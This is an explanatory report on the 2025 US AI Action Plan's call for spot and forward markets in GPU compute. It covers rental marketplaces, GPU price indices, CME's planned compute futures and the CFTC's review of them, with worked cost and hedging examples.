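# Spot and Forward Markets for Compute in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

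## What the Plan proposed and why

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Few organisations own enough of it, so most rent. The most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200. They are usually rented by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Sellers include hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, which are younger companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs.

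On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of the Plan concerns regulation, data centres, energy and exports. In one short passage, the White House recommended improving "the financial market for compute" so that startups and academics could get large amounts of processing power without signing long contracts.

### Four sentences on compute

The recommendation comes first in the list of actions under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and modify, and the White House wanted American ones to become global standards in research and parts of business. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) presented the compute market as a means to that end. Universities and startups can hardly build open models without access to the chips.

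The Plan makes its argument in four sentences. It says that companies seeking large-scale compute must often sign long-term contracts with hyperscalers, at a cost "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". Because the United States has solved this problem for other goods through spot and forward markets, the Plan argues, the federal government can work with industry to speed up the growth of a similar market for compute. The Plan does not name a commodity or explain which features of compute make it comparable. Oil and natural gas, the usual examples, come from commentary such as Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025).

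The Plan names three public partners for this work: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president; and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a National Science Foundation programme that gives researchers computing power. None of them regulates a financial market. The list does not include the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures and other derivatives.

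The passage also has no budget, deadline or lead agency. Two of the other four actions under the same heading do have a lead agency. OSTP leads work on a research strategy, and the Commerce Department leads the promotion of open models among smaller businesses. Dean Ball, who led the drafting, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that the Plan's recommendations were a "concrete to do list" for the federal government. The compute item fits that description poorly, since no official could tell from it what to do first or when the job was done.

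### Spot, forward and futures

A spot market is a market for immediate delivery at the current price. A forward contract is a private agreement to deliver something at a set future time for a price fixed now. A futures contract is a standardised forward that trades on a regulated exchange, where a clearing house guarantees that both sides will be paid. Friedman (2025), in *The coming GPU futures market*, explained that a contract made today gives an airline the stable fuel price it wants and an oil driller the predictable revenue it wants. Speculators take on the remaining risk in the hope of profit. The White House mentioned only spot and forward markets, though much of the later activity has been in futures.

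"Spot" means something different in cloud computing than in commodity markets, where a spot buyer owns what it has bought. A cloud provider's "spot instance" is spare capacity that the provider rents out at a discount and can take back when it wants the machines for someone else. The risk of losing the machines is tolerable for work that can stop and restart, but much less so for a long training run on many linked GPUs.

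Forward purchases of compute also already exist. A lab makes one when it reserves GPUs from a cloud company for next year at a price agreed today. But small buyers lack a forward contract they can use. Each seller negotiates terms separately, which makes offers hard to compare. Reservations cover large amounts of compute for long periods, and buyers often have no easy way to resell hours they turn out not to need. The difficulty of reselling matters more for compute than for oil, because GPU-hours cannot be stored.

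### What a long contract costs a small lab

Suppose a university lab needs 128 GPUs for a two-week training run, or 128 × 24 × 14 = 43,008 GPU-hours. At an illustrative short-term price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the run costs $107,520. If the only offer is a one-year reservation at an illustrative $2.00 per GPU-hour, the lab must buy 128 × 8,760 = 1,121,280 GPU-hours for $2,242,560. It would pay almost 21 times as much, even though the hourly price is a fifth lower.

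| What the lab does | Net cost | Cost per GPU-hour it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for two weeks at $2.50 | $107,520 | $2.50 |
| Reserves a year at $2.00 and leaves the rest idle | $2,242,560 | $52.14 |
| Reserves a year and resells the rest at $1.50 | $625,152 | $14.54 |
| Reserves a year and resells the rest at $1.98 | $107,581 | $2.50 |

At these prices, the reservation costs less than short-term rental only if the lab uses the GPUs more than 80% of the time, or about 292 days a year. Reselling unused hours helps a great deal, but to match the cost of a two-week rental, the lab would have to resell every remaining hour at 99% of what it paid. It would also need enough credit to sign a $2.2 million contract.

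The prices in this example are invented, but buyers have described the same situation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that a startup or laboratory wanting 1,000 GPUs often had to commit for two to three years to get a low price. Evan Conrad described a similar experience in *SF Compute*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. His company wanted to train audio models and asked providers for one month of GPUs, but they would only sell him a year. He accepted, planning to use one month and sell the other eleven, and then owed about $500,000 every 30 days with about $500,000 in the bank. The company survived by finding new renters each month and became a GPU marketplace instead of an AI lab.

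### Why sellers want long commitments

Conrad was angry with the providers at the time, but he has since come round to their view because they rely on debt. According to Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom*, neoclouds pay for their buildings and chips mainly with borrowed money. A lender can treat a data centre as an asset with a 15-year life. GPUs lose value much faster, so lenders heavily discount them as collateral and look for something else to rely on.

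Neoclouds borrow against a customer's promise to pay. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* (a different newsletter from Lambert's) describes the usual sequence. A neocloud first gets a commitment of at least three years from a large AI lab, then borrows heavily against it, buys GPUs and energy, and builds the site. By the time the site opens, there is almost never any capacity left for a university. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, lenders in 2026 require either a contract for the output or a guarantee from a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating before they provide money. Typically, the contract lasts five years and the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines.

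The interest rate also depends on who the customer is. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture firm Wing, reports that CoreWeave could borrow at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate when the customer was a hyperscaler, and at 4.5 to 5.5 points above it for weaker customers, with broadly the same hardware. Financing hardware for a startup therefore costs more than financing it for Microsoft, even if the startup pays the same rent. A grant-funded lab that wants two weeks of compute gives a bank almost nothing to lend against.

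Conrad thinks several cloud companies tried to charge short-term customers enough to cover the risk and failed. A firm that rents ordinary processors to run a website stops buying once the site works, and doesn't much mind the provider's margin. But a firm that trains models can always use more GPUs, so it spends a fixed budget on as many as it can get and switches to any cheaper seller. High short-term prices therefore do not last, and the provider is left with low prices, customers who may leave, and expensive loans.

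Contracts got longer in the year the Plan came out. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* says that its average contract length rose from four years to five and its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion. Terms have loosened somewhat since. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes an August 2026 loan that, unlike CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind, does not depend on customer contracts that last until the debt falls due. The change is modest, and small labs have yet to feel much of it. In June 2026, the investor Anjney Midha complained in Bloomberg's *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* (2026) that these labs still had to pay for big long-term contracts even though they need compute in bursts.

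The White House is right that long contracts shut out small buyers, but its diagnosis omits that lenders finance GPUs because of those contracts. If a market shortens the contracts, lenders will need another reason to lend.

### Four ways a market could widen access

The White House did not explain how a better market would get GPUs to a university lab. Supporters have offered four mechanisms, each of which could fail independently.

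One is the resale of idle capacity. Salmon (2025) argued in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that once a spot market exists, every buyer becomes a potential seller. A company whose project ends early could sell its remaining months, so the fear of being stuck with them would no longer deter buyers. This would help the lab in the example only if large customers have spare hours and contracts that allow them to sell.

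Markets could also sell GPU time in short lots of a week or a month, with no further commitment. This is the most direct answer to the lab's problem, but it depends on someone else carrying the risk that the GPUs go unrented for the rest of the year. The essay *Intelligence Futures* adds that research schedules slip. A lab that books two weeks in March may not be ready until May, so it needs to be able to reschedule or resell its slot.

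The third mechanism is price transparency. Salmon described a buyer who phones Amazon or CoreWeave for a quote and has little way of knowing what others pay. Public prices would let small buyers shop around and might force sellers to compete. But Salmon thought it just as possible that a transparent market would raise demand faster than supply and push margins up.

Hedging, the last mechanism, is the only one that addresses the lenders directly. A data centre owner without a five-year tenant risks a collapse in rents before the loan is repaid. If the owner could lock in a rental price through forwards or futures, a bank might lend without the tenant, and some of the new GPUs would be available for short rentals. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* made this case in May 2026, arguing that investors and banks might back smaller companies if they could hedge their biggest risks.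 The weak point of the idea is that lenders might not accept a price hedge in place of a signed customer, because it protects the owner against falling rents but not against a lack of tenants.

### Early reactions

Few commentators in July and August 2025 paid the proposal much attention. Friedman called it one of the more obscure parts of the Plan. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, mentioned it in part of a sentence in its recap, *Trump's Plan for AI*. CNAS, a Washington think tank, annotated the Plan passage by passage in *Noteworthy* (2025), and its only comment on access to compute praised the NAIRR.

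Those who did discuss it mostly liked it. Mowshowitz (2025), in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, read it as a plan to turn compute into a commodity and counted it among the ideas that seemed "purely good", though he complained that many of the Plan's provisions were too weak to reach their goals. Lambert also welcomed it, but worried that if the government spread a big pool of compute across every university, no single group would have enough to train a serious model. He also pointed out that the executive branch has few ways to move money or make rules on its own, and that much of its influence lies in signalling.

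The warmest response came from people with a commercial interest in compute markets. Bochev (2025), who runs Compute Exchange, a marketplace for AI infrastructure, quoted the passage with approval in *AI isn't having a '90s internet moment* and called for open standards that would let customers compare offers and move work between providers. On 29 July, six days after the Plan came out, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced a partnership to build a tradable market for GPU time. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* dates the start of serious work on that market to the previous year, before the Plan was published.

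Most of the doubts were about how the Plan would achieve its aims. Interconnect called the mechanism "a black box but an intriguing one", and guessed that agencies might pool GPUs from several neoclouds and offer them to university labs at a preferential price. That would be closer to a subsidy than to a commodity market. Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, thought the Plan's wide scope might make it hard to carry out. The compute market was meant to serve open models, and ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* argued that for American open models to catch up with Chinese ones, the government would have to put nine-figure sums into nonprofit developers or compel the leading labs to release their models, unless those labs came to see a business case for doing so.

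## Marketplaces that sell GPU time

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, tried to create a spot market for computing power more than ten years before the Plan. Flanagan (2013), in *Deutsche Borse Launches Venue for Trading Excess IT Capacity*, described its joint venture with the Berlin company Zimory. Businesses, public agencies and research institutes would use it to buy extra computing power and storage or sell their spare capacity.

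The Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange opened in 2014 and closed in 2016. To make one provider's capacity interchangeable with another's, the exchange had to define a standard unit across many kinds of processor and connect each provider's cloud software to the exchange's own. Both tasks were too difficult and too expensive.

Standardising GPU time is somewhat easier today because so much of the demand is for a few Nvidia chips. But it is still hard, and the current marketplaces differ mainly in how they work around the difficulty.

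### An order on SF Compute

The marketplace San Francisco Compute (SF Compute) grew out of Conrad's unwanted one-year contract. It runs an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell. SF Compute's *Supercomputers you can sublease* advertises contracts ranging from one node (a server with eight GPUs) for one hour to thousands of nodes for several years. The company also builds data centres and clusters, so it is a seller as well as a marketplace.

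SF Compute's *Orders* explains that a buyer must specify a hardware type, a number of nodes, a start and end time, and a maximum price per node-hour. An order can start immediately; otherwise, its times must fall on a fixed grid. By default, a buy order fills completely or not at all, and SF Compute cancels it if nothing on the order book matches. The buyer can instead choose to leave the order open or accept a partial fill. The buyer's balance and credit line must cover the whole order, but the buyer doesn't have to commit to a year.

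The order that reached the book first sets the price. In an example from the documentation that uses illustrative prices, a buyer offers up to $18 per node-hour and pays $15, or about $1.88 per GPU-hour.

The buyer then owns a block of time in its account. If the block starts immediately, SF Compute assigns a machine within about a minute, and the buyer can log in after up to ten more minutes of downloading and booting.

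Customers can also resell time they have bought. Suppose a startup has bought one node for 12 hours and its job finishes after eight. It can offer the last four hours at a minimum price. If they sold at $8 per node-hour, the startup would get $32, less a fee, in account credits. Other customers can buy the time in pieces as small as one node for one minute, and the startup gets at least five minutes' warning before its node shuts down. SF Compute tells customers that the time they offer may not sell.

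Buyers can also make a cheaper kind of commitment, the callable reservation, by listing their own hours for resale at up to 1.5 times the most they were willing to pay. If somebody buys those hours, the original buyer loses the machines at a minute's notice, along with anything on their disks, and receives the higher price minus the fee. A cloud provider's spot instance carries a similar risk of interruption without the compensation.

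Conrad told The Deep View that SF Compute finds customers for cluster owners whose lenders insist on long contracts, and lets those customers sell parts of their contracts back. The lender still gets a long commitment, but the customer carries the risk of idle hours. Resale reduces that risk only if someone buys the hours.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works. SF Compute says its average customer earns back 25% of its spending through resale. A customer could reach that figure by reselling a quarter of its hours at full price or half of them at half price, so the figure does not show how much time is resold or at what discount. SF Compute also says that its own research product, givemeanode, acts as a market maker, regularly buying and selling on the order book. Some of the demand for resold hours may therefore come from the company itself. SF Compute has published no figure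 for traded volume. Investors are nonetheless optimistic. eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity* (2025) reported a valuation of $300 million.

### Compute Exchange moves from auctions to quotes

Compute Exchange, Bochev's company, launched in January 2025 with backing from the trading firm DRW, whose chief executive, Don Wilson, is a co-founder. It began with auctions, holding the first public one on 25 February. Buyers bid on whole configurations that suited their needs, according to Network World's *Compute Exchange aims to disrupt AI compute access with auction-based platform*. In April the company promised weekly and eventually daily auctions, and said it had "facilitated over $1 billion in compute supply". That figure seems to count what sellers offered, and the company did not say how much buyers bought.

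The daily auctions do not seem to have lasted, if they ever started. In October 2025, Compute Exchange opened a request-for-quote service covering more than 75 providers (Compute Exchange, 2025), and quotes have since become the core of its business. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases* (2026) describes the process. A buyer states its requirements, the company passes them to providers likely to have matching machines, and the buyer compares the offers on specifications, location, service terms and price. The buyer learns a provider's name only after shortlisting its offer. The provider pays a fee if the deal closes.

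The company acts as a broker, which is useful to a lab that cannot contact 400 sales teams itself. It does not attempt the standardisation that Deutsche Börse failed to achieve, so buyers must compare offers themselves. It still aims to introduce automated matching and spot trading. Carmen Li, now chief executive, told SiliconANGLE that requests had ranged from one node to 20,000, and that the company could fill no more than about 40% of the volume requested because it lacked inventory.

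A GPU shortage may explain the unfilled requests, and also the retreat from auctions, because providers that have sold out have little need for a new sales channel. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in early 2026 that half the providers asked for 64 H100s or H200s had sold out, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due online before August or September.

### Package bids

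An order book suits a buyer who wants identical machines and can do without them, but it works much less well for a buyer with more complicated needs. Suppose three lots are for sale for the same two weeks. Lots A and B each contain 64 H100s in the same cluster, and lot C contains 64 B200s, which are faster. A lab's training run needs either 128 linked H100s or the 64 B200s, so A or B alone would be useless to it. The lab would pay $120,000 for A and B together, or $130,000 for C. One startup bids $50,000 for A, another bids $55,000 for B, and a larger company bids $140,000 for C.

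If the lots sell separately, the lab may win A for slightly more than $50,000 and then face a new rival offering $75,000 for B. Completing the pair would cost over $125,000, more than the run is worth to the lab, but stopping would leave it with 64 GPUs that it cannot use. If it also bids on C as insurance, it may win all the lots, and a cautious lab will avoid the auction because of these risks.

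In a combinatorial auction, the lab can submit a package bid offering $120,000 for A and B together or $130,000 for C, but not both. The auctioneer then chooses the compatible set of bids with the highest total.

| Who wins | Total of winning bids |
|---|---|
| Lab takes A and B, company takes C | $260,000 |
| Startups take A and B, company takes C | $245,000 |
| Startups take A and B, lab takes C | $235,000 |

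The lab gets its H100s. If the bid for B had been $75,000, the startups and the company would have won with $265,000, and the lab would have owed nothing.

SF Compute's all-or-nothing orders already let a lab avoid winning only some of the identical nodes it needs. But each order names a single hardware type, so a lab can't place one order for either H100s or B200s. SF Compute describes software that checks the current offers for every acceptable type and buys the cheapest, which works if suitable machines are on sale at that moment. A lab that leaves standing bids for both types could win both.

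OneChronos and Auctionomics want to run combinatorial auctions for compute. These auctions are computationally demanding because the number of possible packages grows rapidly, from seven with three lots to more than a quadrillion with 50. OneChronos already runs such auctions for US shares and says that venue averaged $12.66 billion in trades a day in January 2026, but shares are far more uniform than GPU clusters. For compute, Salmon expected AI agents to turn buyers' plain-English requirements into structured bids.

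Auctionomics and OneChronos plan to auction forward contracts for GPU time, and they named universities among the intended users. Milgrom, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Auctionomics, would not explain to Upstarts Media what the basic unit for sale is, and OneChronos named no participants. Salmon heard hints in September 2025 that a launch was imminent, but there is still no public sign of one. OneChronos opened a new market in March 2026, but it was for foreign exchange. The GPU auction has no published lot size, price or volume.

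Even if the auction opens, package bidding has a drawback for small buyers. In the example, the lab's winning bid covers A and B together, so another lab can't clearly tell from it what 64 H100s alone should cost. The auction allocates machines well but does less to make prices transparent, which supporters of a compute market also want.

### Other venues and their terms

Several newer venues sell shorter or more flexible lots. Mithril's *Compute overview* describes reservations of linked nodes for between three hours and two weeks, and interruptible capacity for buyers who set a maximum price. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) invited sealed bids for H100 nodes by the week, from August 2026 to January 2027, and promised to quote a buyback price for unused time. A lab could buy only two weeks in October, for example. Fluence opened auctions for reserved clusters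 with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries, according to a company announcement carried by Fortune (2026).

Hyperbolic addresses the integration problem with software that puts about 30 neoclouds behind one interface. Its chief executive, Jasper Zhang, has said that 250,000 developers use the platform and that about $200 million of GPU capacity a year connects to it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026). Hyperbolic's *Reserved Clusters FAQ* lists a typical minimum reservation of eight GPUs for a month, starting at $10,000. That is only about $1.71 per GPU-hour, so the figure may reflect older chips or prices.

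Nvidia also has a marketplace, described in *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*, where buyers can browse its cloud partners' capacity. But each partner can reject a request, and the buyer and partner still negotiate a contract.

| Venue | Status in late 2026 | Smallest purchase | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF Compute | Open | 8 GPUs for one hour | Set by the order book | Not published |
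| Compute Exchange | Open for quotes | Requests start at 8 GPUs | Quoted privately | At most about 40% of requested volume filled |
| OneChronos and Auctionomics | No sign of a launch | Not published | None | None |
| Hyperbolic | Open | Usually 8 GPUs for a month | From $10,000 a month | About $200 million of capacity a year connected |
| Mithril | Open | Three hours, for reservations | Varies with supply and demand | Not published |
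| Computable | Bidding in its first auction closed on 31 July | One week | Sealed bids | No results found |

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two rough measures of the market price from mid-October. An index of neocloud transactions was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The 128-GPU, two-week run would cost about $118,000 at the lower price and $152,000 at the higher one.

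### What a GPU-hour leaves out

Some of that gap is the usual difference between list prices and negotiated ones. Some of it may come from differences in the product, because an hour on one GPU can be worth much more than an hour on another of the same model. A training run across 16 servers needs fast links between them, or the GPUs sit idle much of the time while data arrives. Servers without those links would still be fine for 16 separate small jobs. The amount of memory on each chip determines how many chips a model needs. Region matters to a hospital lab whose patient data must stay in the country. Reliability matters for a run that depends on every machine, because when one fails, the run usually has to stop and restart from its last saved state.

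Quality varies enough that SemiAnalysis grades GPU clouds in tiers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel warn in *Shadeform* of inconsistent support and gaps in networking in Bronze, the lowest tier SemiAnalysis still recommends. Shadeform itself is a marketplace in that tier, and it shows buyers which provider supplies each machine. An hourly price alone would hide this information, and Upstarts Media reported that startups have rented GPUs that didn't meet their storage or network needs.

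A narrower product definition would help, but Forward Market Design's *The Race to Build Compute Markets* points out that while specifying more features gives buyers a closer match, it also splits trade into smaller markets. A buyer of H100s in Texas with a particular network might find only one seller and no one to buy the hours back.

Buyers also differ in what they do with the same machine. The 2026 revision of *Agora*, a paper McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam first posted in October 2025, describes running eight language models on a single server with eight B200s, varying the amount of text and the number of requests handled at once. They measured three resources: arithmetic, the movement of data to and from memory, and traffic between the GPUs. The workloads differed by up to 45 times in their use of individual resources, though buyers would pay the same hourly rate for all of them.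 This finding about users doesn't show that one seller's B200 is 45 times better than another's, or that one workload costs 45 times as much to serve.

McDougall and colleagues propose charging a quarter of the usual rate for holding the machine, plus metered charges for each resource, with the total capped at 1.5 times the usual rate. A node-hour that usually costs $20 would cost between $5 and $30, and light users would pay less than they do now. But in their simulations, a provider's revenue rose only when lower bills attracted enough new customers. Revenue rose in 86% of cases when the provider served 15–30% of its potential market but in only 10% when it already served over 60%, so a provider that has sold out has little reason to try the scheme.

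### When a seller cannot deliver

Forward purchases add the risk that the GPUs never arrive. The building may open late, the lender may back out, or the seller may go bankrupt. *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal* (Sean, 2026) describes a project in Texas that had sold up to $7.5 billion of computing over six years to an unnamed AI lab. The power supply was firm, but the financing for the GPUs had not closed, and ChronoScale had to cover the gap until it did. Nothing suggests that the project will fail, but it shows that a seller can commit to years of computing before securing the money for the GPUs.

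How much a buyer loses when a seller fails to deliver depends on whether rental prices have risen or fallen. Sellers are most likely to go bankrupt when prices fall, and the buyer can then replace the hours cheaply, though it may lose anything it paid in advance. When prices rise, sellers are tempted to break contracts for better offers, and Upstarts Media reported that providers have pulled back GPU contracts for higher bidders. A lab that had booked 43,008 GPU-hours at $2.50 each would pay an extra $43,008 to replace them at a market price of $3.50, assuming it could find them.

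SiliconANGLE reported that Compute Exchange reviews a seller's purchase orders and data-centre agreements before listing future capacity. This can catch sellers with no real plan to deliver, but it doesn't compensate buyers if delivery fails despite a sound plan. On SF Compute, the buyer pays when an order fills, so a lab that books ahead also depends on SF Compute staying in business. Sellers, in turn, worry that buyers won't pay. Littlepage, who runs OneChronos, told Salmon that combinatorial auctions can handle limits on who trades with whom. That would help a cautious seller avoid a weak buyer, but it would do little to help a new startup.

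### Who has gained

These marketplaces have made one real improvement by letting a startup with cash buy eight GPUs for an hour, or a cluster for two weeks, without signing a year-long contract. The startup can also reserve more than it is sure to need and try to sell the rest. Zhang's argument for resale, reported in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), is sound. A company can protect itself against rising rents and still have to pay for reserved machines it no longer needs, and only another user can take over those machines.

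These marketplaces are small, however. The ChronoScale contract alone could be worth $1.25 billion a year, about six times the value of the capacity that Zhang says connects to Hyperbolic. A small lab must also compete for the GPU time they sell with every other buyer that has no contract because of the shortage.

There is even less evidence about academics. None of the venues publishes a breakdown of its customers. Hyperbolic's 250,000 developers could include anyone from hobbyists to funded companies. SF Compute lists MIT and the open-model developer Nous Research as partners but does not say whether they buy GPU time or how much. It is reasonable to think some startups have benefited, since the short lots exist and the companies selling them are still in business, but there is no comparable reason to think many universities have. A research grant is usually a fixed sum, so it buys fewer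 GPU hours when rental prices rise, and sellers have no reason to reserve hours for researchers.

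## Futures on GPU rental prices and the regulator's review

A startup that rents GPUs a month at a time avoids a long contract, but it can't know what the next month will cost. A futures contract on rental prices would let it fix most of that cost in advance. CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, planned to list two such contracts on 5 October 2026. The CFTC has not yet approved them, and trading is unlikely to start before early 2027.

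### How a rental price index works

CME's contracts would settle in cash, so the two sides need a published price to calculate what is owed. That price is a rental price index, the average hourly price of renting one kind of GPU. A data company builds the index by collecting prices for that chip, excluding any that aren't comparable, and combining the rest, perhaps giving more weight to larger sellers. It publishes a new figure regularly, often daily.

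The company's main decision is which prices to gather. Advertised rates are easy to find, but many customers negotiate lower ones. Completed rentals show what customers paid, but most large deals are private. The choice can greatly change the result, as the 79-cent gap between the two mid-October measures of the H100 price showed.

CME chose indices from Silicon Data, which the trading firm DRW backs. Markets Media's *CME, Silicon Data Offer First Compute Futures* (2026) describes the indices as daily benchmarks of on-demand rental rates, which customers pay when they rent without a long commitment. A rival, Ornn, has an index that tracks live-traded spot prices, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*. A long reservation can cost much more or less per hour than either index shows.

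### CME's contracts and their rivals

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract that follows the H100 index and another that follows the B200 index. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for an average month. Traders could choose among 36 monthly contracts, extending three years ahead. Each would stop trading on the last business day of its month and then settle in cash. If the final index price is above the agreed price, the buyer receives the difference for all 730 hours, and if it is below, the buyer pays it.

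The contract's small size suits small buyers. The university lab that needed 43,008 GPU-hours for its two-week run could hedge with 59 contracts. To trade electronically and hold to settlement, a customer who is not a CME member would pay exchange fees of $6.85 per contract, or less than a cent per GPU-hour, plus a broker's charges.

Several other exchanges have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced in May 2026 that it would launch futures on Ornn's index. Architect, a newer exchange company, also chose Ornn and has bought a US-regulated venue where it could list contracts, according to Hoodline (2026). Nodal, another US exchange, wants to list compute futures too. Compute Desk, a startup, is developing price indices and the technology for futures settled by delivering GPU time. Srinivasan (2026) reported its funding in November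 in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*.

### Hedging 64 GPUs for a month

Suppose a startup will need 64 H100s for a month, or 64 × 730 = 46,720 GPU-hours, and expects to pay the market price at that time. It buys 64 futures contracts at an illustrative $2.50 per GPU-hour. Rental prices rise, and the index settles at $3.20, so the startup gains $0.70 per GPU-hour on its contracts, or $32,704. Its supplier charges $3.35, slightly more than the index, so the rental bill is $156,512. After the futures gain, the startup has paid $123,808, or $2.65 per GPU-hour.

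If the index settles at $1.90 instead, the startup loses $28,032 on the contracts. The hedge still works if the supplier's price has also fallen. If the supplier now charges $2.05, the startup's net price is again $2.65. The startup gives up the savings from lower GPU prices in return for protection against price increases.

Before fees, the net price per GPU-hour always follows the same formula:

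net price = futures price + (supplier's price − index price)

The startup knows the futures price from the start, but it still faces basis risk, which is the risk that the gap between the supplier's price and the index will change. If the supplier still charges $2.60 when the index has fallen to $1.90, the startup pays a net $3.20, which is $0.60 more than it would have paid without the hedge.

| Index settles at | Supplier charges | Gain or loss on futures | Net price per GPU-hour |
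|---|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | $3.35 | +$32,704 | $2.65 |
| $1.90 | $2.05 | −$28,032 | $2.65 |
| $1.90 | $2.60 | −$28,032 | $3.20 |
| $3.20 | Has no GPUs left | +$32,704 | No GPU-hours to price |

The gap could be large, because H100s in different clusters are different products. The two October measures differed by 79 cents, which would come to $36,909 over the startup's hours, more than it gained from the hedge when rents rose. CME's notice also does not specify whether the final settlement price is an average over the month or a reading from its last days. An average would suit the startup better, since it uses the GPUs throughout the month.

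The startup also needs cash, because a clearing house requires a deposit, known as margin, from both sides and collects losses as prices move. At an illustrative 20% of the contracts' value, the deposit would be $23,360. If the futures price then fell to $1.90 before the rental began, the startup would have to pay in another $28,032, weeks before it saw any benefit from lower rents. If it couldn't pay, its broker would close the position. Rents might then recover, leaving the startup with the loss and no protection. A university lab could have even more trouble, because a grant that pays for compute may not allow for margin calls.

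The most important limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that the contract pays money and does not secure a GPU. During a shortage, the startup might collect $32,704 and find that every provider has sold out. The money would help it outbid other buyers only if a provider still had GPUs to rent. A fixed-price reservation covers both the price risk and the availability risk, but it brings back the problem of long commitments.

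### What owners and lenders would get

Data centre owners would sell the same contracts instead of buying them. An owner with 64 H100s and no tenant could sell 64 contracts at $2.50. If the index fell to $1.90 and the owner rented out every hour at that price, the rent of $88,768 and the futures gain of $28,032 would total $116,800, or $2.50 per GPU-hour. But if the GPUs stood idle, the owner would have only the $28,032. If the building opened late while rents rose to $3.20, the owner would lose $32,704 on the futures, with no rental income to offset it.

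The length of the futures is also a problem for lenders. CME's contracts would reach only three years ahead, while a typical customer contract lasts five, and in most futures markets the distant months trade thinly. Futures could make a bank more comfortable with a three-year loan or a partly rented site, but they are unlikely to replace the large customer altogether.

*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) lists five conditions for a successful futures contract, taken from a 1986 paper by Black. Prices must vary enough, the spot market must be large, it must be possible to standardise the product, enough firms must want to hedge, and they must lack other ways to manage the risk. Large AI labs already manage the risk through multi-year reservations, which fix the price and secure the machines. The most natural users of the futures are therefore GPU owners without tenants and buyers without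 reservations. Trading firms would have to make up much of the rest of the market.

### The CFTC's doubts

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), dated 19 August, refers to the Plan's recommendation on compute and gives the Plan as one reason for seeking public views. Chairman Michael Selig said in a statement carried by Markets Media, "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute."

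In its request, the CFTC takes the preliminary view that compute may not yet be fungible (one unit interchangeable with another), standardised or liquid enough to support a normal commodity derivatives market. The agency understands that buyers and sellers set most prices in "opaque bilateral transactions", that these private deals account for most of the market's value, and that dominant firms may have a lot of power over prices.

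These doubts matter legally because a US exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Under CFTC guidance, a cash-settled contract should use a settlement price that is reliable, publicly available and timely, and that comes from a reasonably liquid market. The CFTC asks whether any compute price series meets that standard, and whether it should allow a contract to settle on data that it may be unable to observe or verify.

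A huge compute market can still have very few visible trades, so its size does not settle the matter. The CFTC cites Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (July 2026), which estimates that the computing hardware installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The top of that range is three times the bottom. Bandi argues that the price of compute reflects both sides of the AI economy, from the cost of chips and energy to the value of running models. If so, people could learn something from a futures price about where AI is going.

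None of the CFTC's 23 questions is about whether futures would get more compute to startups or academics. The closest is about whether a listed contract would change how providers allocate capacity among purchasers. This is understandable, because the agency's job is to prevent fraud and manipulation in derivatives markets, but it means the Plan's original aim has had little part in the review.

### How someone could move an index

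The CFTC asks whether a GPU provider could manipulate an index by changing its own posted rate. Suppose an index is a simple average of ten providers' posted H100 rates. If one provider raises its rate by $1.00, the index rises by 10 cents, and a trader holding 10,000 contracts, which cover 7.3 million GPU-hours, would gain $730,000. If the provider does nearly all its business through private contracts, hardly any customers pay the posted rate, so raising it for a few days costs the provider almost nothing.

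Using the median would make this trick less effective, since one extreme price barely moves a median. Using completed rentals would also help, but those can be manipulated in a different way. For example, an index might average a day's trades on a small marketplace where customers rent 4,000 GPU-hours at $2.50. If two companies with the same owner then trade 1,000 GPU-hours with each other at $3.50, the average rises to $2.70, and apart from the marketplace's fee, the owner has only moved money between its own accounts. The CFTC also raises the possibility that providers could steer capacity towards or away from the venues that feed an index, or refuse to trade while the index is sampling prices.

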